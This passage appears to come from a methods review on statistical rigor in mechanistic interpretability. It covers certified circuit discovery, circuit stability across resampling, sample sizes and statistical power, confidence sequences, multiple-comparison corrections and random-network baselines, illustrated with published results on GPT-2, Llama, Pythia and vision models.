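A different worry is that the discovery method might have produced another circuit if a few of the original examples had been different. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this for any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, such as 60%, and find a circuit from the rest.
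2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Keep a component if it is reliably in more than a required share of the circuits, such as 95%. Exclude it if it is absent equally reliably. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out of the final circuit.

The decisions in the third step then stay the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most *r* examples, whether someone adds, removes or replaces them. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. If *p* is the probability of deletion and *τ* the required share,

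*r* = ⌊ln(1.5 − *τ*) / ln *p*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, the default for images, *r* is 1. The guarantee therefore covers a change to a single image. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would raise *r* to 59, but then the dataset has to be large enough for the remaining 1% to produce a sensible circuit.

These guarantees cover small changes to the data used to find a circuit, while Hadad and colleagues' proofs, described earlier, cover small changes to the input of a fixed circuit. Neither covers new kinds of input, which Anani and colleagues tested separately by finding circuits for 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and running them on other image collections.

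| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (artificially corrupted) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses and settings) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller. But these accuracies are a poor measure of whether a circuit explains the network. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits were not reproducing the network's behavior on those images.

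A better sign is that circuits found afresh on most of the new collections shared more components with the originals when the researchers used certification. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits had fewer connections than ordinary ones (80% fewer in the greater-than task) and were at least as accurate on shifted prompts. Removing components whose inclusion depends on the sample seems to leave a more stable circuit, though not necessarily a complete one.

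### Reading a failed transfer

When a circuit works on the original inputs but fails on a new kind, the model may be using a different mechanism on the new inputs. Researchers have to rule out two less interesting explanations before accepting this one.

The model may fail at the task on the new inputs, as with the photographs, of which the full network classified only 7% correctly. Running the full model on the new inputs first shows whether this happens. Rai and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding tasks that the model does badly. Like the filtering of counterfactual pairs described earlier, this limits the conclusion to inputs the model can handle.

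The discovery method may also be unstable, so that it would find a different circuit even from new prompts of the original variant. To check, a researcher can find two circuits from separate samples of the original variant and test each on the other's test prompts. A circuit's shortfall on the new variant suggests a different mechanism only if it is clearly larger than the shortfall between these two samples. Rai and colleagues measured variation by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't capture variation in the discovery step.

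Instability does not easily explain one of their results, however. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list of objects overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76. The overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. Random variation in circuit discovery would lower the overlap by similar amounts for all pairs, whatever the distance between positions.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) points out that testing an old probe on new data shows how useful the probe is, but not how general the model's knowledge is. To study the model's knowledge, the paper trains a new probe on the new data and measures whether activations there still separate true statements from false ones. If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the information is present in some form, and the old probe's direction was too specific. If both fail, the model may not represent the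 property on those inputs, or may represent it in a way that a linear probe can't find.

A retrained probe can also succeed by learning a new surface cue, just as the original did, so it is worth testing the new probe on the old data too. If each probe works only on its own dataset, this suggests that they rely on different cues or different representations rather than one general direction.

### Generalising to other models

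Everything so far concerns new inputs to the same model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers what researchers learn about other models when they find a circuit in GPT-2. He argues that the field has no agreed answer, partly because it's unclear what would make two circuits in different models the same. He proposes five ways they could correspond.

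| Correspondence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have attention heads that do the same job |
| Developmental | The heads appear at about the same point in training |
| Positional | The heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Relational | The heads come just after heads of another particular type |
| Configurational | The heads occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

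Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and other kinds of correspondence as further evidence. A claim can hold in one respect and fail in another, so a researcher should specify which respects it covers.

He tested the idea on heads that attend to the preceding token, in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Each size had nine versions that differed only in their random starting point. The heads emerged at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps. Their development over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. But their positions varied. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in one of two layers, depending on the starting point. The claim about how the heads develop therefore generalised across these models much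 better than the claim about where they form.

This is a favourable case, as Trott acknowledges. The heads are simple, the models were trained on the same data, and he measured where the heads attend but not whether the models rely on them. The test text was also all of one kind, ten English stories, and the heads behaved very consistently from one story to the next. BERT's neuron 221 also showed this kind of agreement within a corpus.

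One objection is that automatic methods will make such a theory unnecessary, since researchers could analyse every new model from scratch. Trott replies that they would still need a way to describe how the results differ and to predict which models will be alike. His framework mentions prompts only in a footnote, as another thing that could vary. The transfer results suggest that prompts deserve a larger place. Two models could match on two-person sentences but differ on three-person ones, so a functional claim about them has to specify the inputs on which their heads do the same job.

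## How many inputs a test needs

A test can use the right kind of input and still miss a failure because it uses too few inputs. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect or failure of a stated size if it exists. A test with 80% power to detect a ten-point drop in accuracy misses one such drop in five, and misses smaller drops more often. A finding of "no difference" therefore means little unless the researcher states how large a difference the test would probably have detected.

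To plan for a given power, a researcher chooses a smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would matter to the conclusion. The researcher also identifies the unit of sampling, which is whatever the claim generalises over. For a claim about one neuron, the unit is the input. For a claim about a model's neurons in general, the unit is the neuron, so testing the same five neurons on a thousand more inputs still gives a sample of five. Testing a claim about many phrasings requires many templates, and testing a claim about a family of models requires many models.

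### Sample sizes for common questions

If an explanation fails on 1% of inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs include no failure is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A researcher therefore needs 299 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and one who sees no failures in 299 can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For other small failure rates, the number of inputs needed is about 3 divided by the rate. Huang and colleagues tested each explanation on about 20 phrases that fitted it. Even 20 successes out of 20 would show only, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 14%. This calculation ignores how bad each failure is, unlike the percentile bound described earlier.

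Estimating a rate usually takes more inputs than detecting a failure. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for any score between 0 and 1:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the half-width of the interval around the estimate, and *δ* is the chance that the interval misses the true average. For an interval of ±0.05 with 95% confidence, *n* is 738. Halving the width to ±0.025 takes four times as many inputs. The formula is conservative because it holds however the scores vary. If each input simply passes or fails and about 90% pass, the usual normal approximation gives only 139 inputs for ±0.05.

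To compare two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, on separate groups of inputs, the number needed in each group is about

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Telling 0.90 from 0.80 takes about 199 inputs per group, while telling 0.90 from 0.85 takes about 686.

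Comparing two circuits on the same inputs often takes fewer inputs than running each on its own set. Suppose the better circuit alone succeeds on 11% of inputs and the worse circuit alone succeeds on 1%, so their success rates differ by ten percentage points. About 92 inputs are then enough to detect the difference, because inputs on which the circuits agree don't add noise to the comparison.

### Prompts from the same template

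These calculations assume independent inputs. Prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional prompt adds less information than a prompt from a new template. If a test has *n* prompts with *m* from each template, and results within a template have a correlation of *ρ*, the prompts are worth

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 1,000 prompts from 10 templates and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 20.8, and the prompts are worth about 48.

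| Templates | Prompts from each | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the correlation within each template is 0.2, prompts from ten templates can never give more information than 50 independent prompts (10/0.2), however many the researcher generates. Wang and colleagues' 100,000 indirect-object sentences came from 15 templates. With the same correlation, they would give at most as much information as 75 independent sentences.

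This limit applies only if the claim extends to templates outside the test. The researcher can measure uncertainty for such a claim by resampling whole templates instead of single prompts.

### Planning a sample and checking it afterwards

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated their sample size before comparing how well people could predict neurons in nine image models. In a pilot study on two of the models, with members of their own lab as participants, success rates differed by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. They considered a difference of at least 10 points practically relevant, and calculated that they needed 86 neurons per model to detect a 10-point difference with 95% power at the 1% significance level. They chose 1% so that they could run up to five tests with an overall false-positive rate of 5%.

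They also chose to collect 30 answers for each neuron, which keeps the standard error of its success rate to at most 0.09, just within their limit of 0.1. Each person could do 40 trials without losing concentration, so 86 neurons would have required 64.5 people per model. They settled on 84 neurons and 63 people. Recruiting more people for the same neurons would have measured each neuron more precisely but done little to improve conclusions about whole models.

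Most differences between models were not significant when people saw real images as examples. Because of how the study was planned, this is fair evidence against differences of ten points or more, but not against smaller ones. However, nine models make 36 pairs, and correcting for 36 tests instead of five lowers the power for any one pair to about 85%.

Researchers can also check afterwards whether a larger sample changes the result. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied how models that process images and text keep track of where objects are. They patched activations between pairs of images, first with 50 pairs per condition and later with 100. They measured the peak effect, which is the probability of the answer that the patch should produce minus the probability of the original answer, at the layer where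 this difference is largest.

Across 132 conditions, the median change in the peak effect was 0.010 and the largest was 0.234. Of the 119 changes that could be tested for significance, five had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Fifty pairs were therefore enough for most of these experiments, but worked better for some than for others. The median change was below 0.01 in both models Cui and colleagues checked when they patched the last position in the prompt, but it was 0.044 in one model and 0.061 in the other when they patched only the parts of the image containing objects.

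The check also has weaknesses. If the 100 pairs include the original 50, the estimate moves by only half the difference in average effect between the old pairs and the new ones. Comparing 50 pairs with 50 others also has little power. If the effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, a difference must be about 0.28 or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### How much discovered circuits vary

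When researchers use data to find a circuit, a different sample can change the circuit itself as well as its score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using the usual kind of method, which chooses connections by their combined scores across inputs. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the scores exactly by intervening on one connection at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's score across inputs was often about half its mean. With a fast approximation of the kind researchers use in practice, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

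Averaging over many inputs reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 10% of the mean. But a circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out, so a 10% error can change whether a connection near the cut-off is included.

Méloux and colleagues changed the data in three ways. In the bootstrap, they resampled the original dataset with replacement 100 times, so some examples appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table shows the average overlap between the resulting circuits, measured as before.

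| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
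| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The bootstrap changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is odd because a bootstrap should imitate the variation among new datasets. The original and new datasets probably differed in some other way. For example, the indirect-object circuits in Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment, but on only 15% with new datasets. The averages therefore don't show that resampling inherently changes circuits more than paraphrasing does.

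Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations in the table, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets that standard.

Changing the method's settings could alter a circuit even more. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the researchers took the median score across inputs instead of the sum, and replaced activations with those from another input instead of with an average. The overlap with their reference circuit was then 0.086, or three shared connections out of 35. For the indirect-object task, another approximation produced an overlap of 0.071, or one shared connection out of 14.

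Varying several settings at once produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one of these circuits, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. Changing the amount of noise used to corrupt the inputs also changed which connections the method selected.

Circuits with different connections may still do the same job. The two greater-than circuits with only three connections in common disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined this more directly, using a task where the model has to continue a repeated sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. For each of five Pythia models, they did three runs on each of five samples of tokens, which gave 75 circuits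 in total.

Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs with equally common tokens. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range generally helped with tokens from the other ranges too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency ranges were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

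A null result like this needs evidence that the test could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues had 80% power to detect an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, on the tokens used to find the circuit. They also trained six small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their procedure detected the difference. They therefore have good evidence against a large difference in mechanism between rare and common tokens, at least in how components connect.

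### Checking results while a test is running

The sample sizes above apply if the researcher fixes *n* in advance and tests once. Researchers often check after each batch and stop when the result looks convincing. If there is no real effect and they test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a way to check repeatedly without this problem. The researcher first specifies a population of inputs, a population of interventions (such as which activations to replace and where the replacements come from), and a score between 0 and 1. The researcher then estimates the average score over both populations.

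An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average at one chosen sample size. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every input, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version applies Hoeffding's inequality at every *n* and divides the allowed error among them:

*δ<sub>n</sub>* = 6*δ* / (π²*n*²)

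The values *δ<sub>n</sub>* add up to *δ* over all *n*. Each interval then has a half-width of √(ln(2/*δ<sub>n</sub>*) / (2*n*)). In this version, allowing checks at any time raises the number of inputs needed for an interval of ±0.05 from 738 to 4,172.

A second version reduces the cost by treating the test as a series of bets. For each candidate value *m* of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each score will be above or below *m*. After *n* scores *Y*₁ to *Y<sub>n</sub>*, the gambler has

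*K<sub>n</sub>*(*m*) = ∏ (1 + *λ<sub>t</sub>*(*Y<sub>t</sub>* − *m*))

where the researcher sets the bet *λ<sub>t</sub>* before seeing score *t*. If *m* is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rejects any *m* for which it does. When scores vary little, wrong values are easier to bet against, so the interval shrinks faster. In 500 simulated tests with a check after every ten inputs, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

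Asiaee applied both versions to indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small. For each pair of prompts, he restored a circuit's heads to their activations from the clean prompt and calculated the recovery score, clipping it to between 0 and 1. The table shows how many pairs he needed to establish that average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Heads restored | Estimated recovery | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.90, betting | 0.95, betting |
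|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, no circuit reached 0.95 within 2,000 pairs. The seven-head circuit needed the most pairs with betting because its recovery was only just above 0.95.

Restoring the three heads' activations from the clean prompt is enough to restore most of the answer, but this doesn't show that those heads make up the whole circuit. The heads copy the remaining name to the output, and the restored activations already reflect what earlier heads computed.

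### Searching for failures without biasing the average

After seeing a few failures, a researcher may want to test more cases like them, but the failure rate in that sample will be higher than in the declared population. Asiaee corrects for this with importance weights, as described earlier for neuron explanations. The researcher draws each intervention from the declared population with probability 1 − *α*, and otherwise from a search distribution that can depend on all earlier results.

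Suppose that 1% of interventions always fail and the rest always succeed, and that a share *α* = 0.3 of the sample comes from a search that draws only interventions that fail. About 30.7% of the sample will then be failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, so the weighted failure rate is 1%, which matches the true rate. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − *α*), here about 1.43, so a few unusual cases can't dominate the average.

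In Asiaee's comparisons, a search that learned from past failures needed more inputs than random sampling. He tested compressed versions of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. To certify that one version matched the original network on at least 90% of interventions, random sampling took a median of 1,217 inputs over five runs, and the search took 3,800. To show that another version matched on less than 70%, the medians were 88 and 118. But almost half the interventions in the second comparison produced failures, so random sampling found them immediately. The search should help more when failures are rare, which these experiments did not test.

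### Choosing the best of many components

If none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads affected a behaviour and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, about seven would still appear to affect it by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. The number of inputs needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. By Hoeffding's formula, an interval of ±0.05 takes 738 inputs for a single head. With the correction, such intervals take 1,732 inputs for all 144 heads and 2,816 for all 32,491 connections.

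Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the components that pass. This is less strict and often suits a broad scan whose results the researcher will test again.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that, without any correction, a test can find significant correlations in a network that has learned nothing. It compares the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with activations in a BERT model with random weights. Some directions in the activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level. The paper leaves out the correction deliberately and says these weak correlations would probably not survive it.

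Even with a correction, the best component's estimated effect is likely to be too high. If 144 heads have no effect and their estimates have independent errors, the highest estimate will average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.05, that head would appear to recover 13% of the behaviour. Cui and colleagues' peak effects may have a milder form of this bias, because they are the highest values across layers. Measuring the chosen component again on fresh inputs removes the bias, and no further correction is needed if the researcher tests only that component.

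### Reusing discovery data

The same bias arises when a researcher uses one dataset both to choose a setting and to report how well it works. Cui and colleagues tried to correct mistakes about the positions of objects by amplifying the directions that encode position. They chose the amount of amplification that corrected the most mistakes, then reported the success rate on the same set of mistakes.

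To check this result, they chose the amount using about 70% of the mistakes and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with random directions as a control.

| Images, model and relation | Corrected with position directions | Corrected with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B, left or right | 10 of 31 | 5 of 31 |
| Photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B, above or below | 8 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
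| Photographs, Gemma-3-4b, left or right | 9 of 41 | 7 of 41 |
| Photographs, Gemma-3-4b, above or below | 6 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Composite images, Qwen2-VL-2B, left or right | 15 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| Composite images, Gemma-3-4b, left or right | 78 of 134 | 17 of 134 |

The success rates on the held-out mistakes were close to the original rates, so reusing the data had not inflated the original rates much. Cui and colleagues also conclude that position directions did far better than random ones. The composite images strongly support this conclusion, but the photographs support it less, because three of their four differences are small enough to be due to chance, including a difference of only two images.

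Splitting the data between forming a claim and testing it leaves fewer inputs for the test, but using a larger set for both steps still tests the claim on the inputs that suggested it. A held-out set also loses its value if the researcher keeps revising the claim after looking at the results.

### Comparing with random networks

A result can be far above chance without reflecting anything the network has learned. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, which a probe can use. Adding more inputs only makes such a result more statistically significant.

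*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends applying the same method to versions of the network with random weights. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* is how many of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

The number of random networks limits how small the p-value can be. The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 networks and 0.0099 with 100. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value below about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks, however many inputs there are.

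On 1,000 film-review sentences, linear probes detected sentiment well above chance in every layer of a trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than on 100 networks with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the probes did better on BERT than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

The other layers may still contain the information, since the words themselves carry much of it and some survives even random processing. The comparison tests whether training improved on that. In a third experiment, on the small language model Pythia-160M, the random versions kept the trained word embeddings. Probes on these embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of named places. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

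Other controls include randomising a single block of layers to test what that block contributes, shuffling the labels to test whether the probe can fit noise, and probing a partly trained model to see when the information appeared during training.

### More inputs from the wrong population

A larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose that a circuit gives the right answer on 99% of sentences from the researcher's templates but only 70% of other sentences, which make up 40% of the intended population. Its success rate on the whole population is then 87.4%. If the researcher tests 100 template sentences and observes 99% success, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval from about 85% to 100%, which happens to include the true rate. With 100,000 template sentences and the same observed success, the interval narrows to between 98.6% and 99.4% and excludes the true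 rate.

Interventions can also come from the wrong population. In his digit experiment, Asiaee replaced some of the network's activations with those from another image, made the matching replacements in a compressed version, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. He chose the replacements at random, giving each activation that the compressed version kept the same probability of being replaced. For a version that merged 512 neurons into 256, the networks agreed on 98.4% of tests when that probability was 0.1, but only 55.9% when it was 0.5.

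Both estimates are precise enough that sampling error can't explain the difference between them. They measure different things, and the first supports only a claim about mild interventions. Testing a million more interventions at a probability of 0.1 would not show what happens at 0.5.

A measurement can also be flawed no matter how many inputs it uses. Some researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from its components, including those the discovery method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

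Even testing every possible input sometimes can't distinguish two explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher sets B to 0, A alone still produces the right output for both inputs, and so does B alone if A is set to 0. A circuit containing only A, a circuit containing only B and a circuit containing both are therefore all perfectly faithful. Other interventions can separate them. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way.
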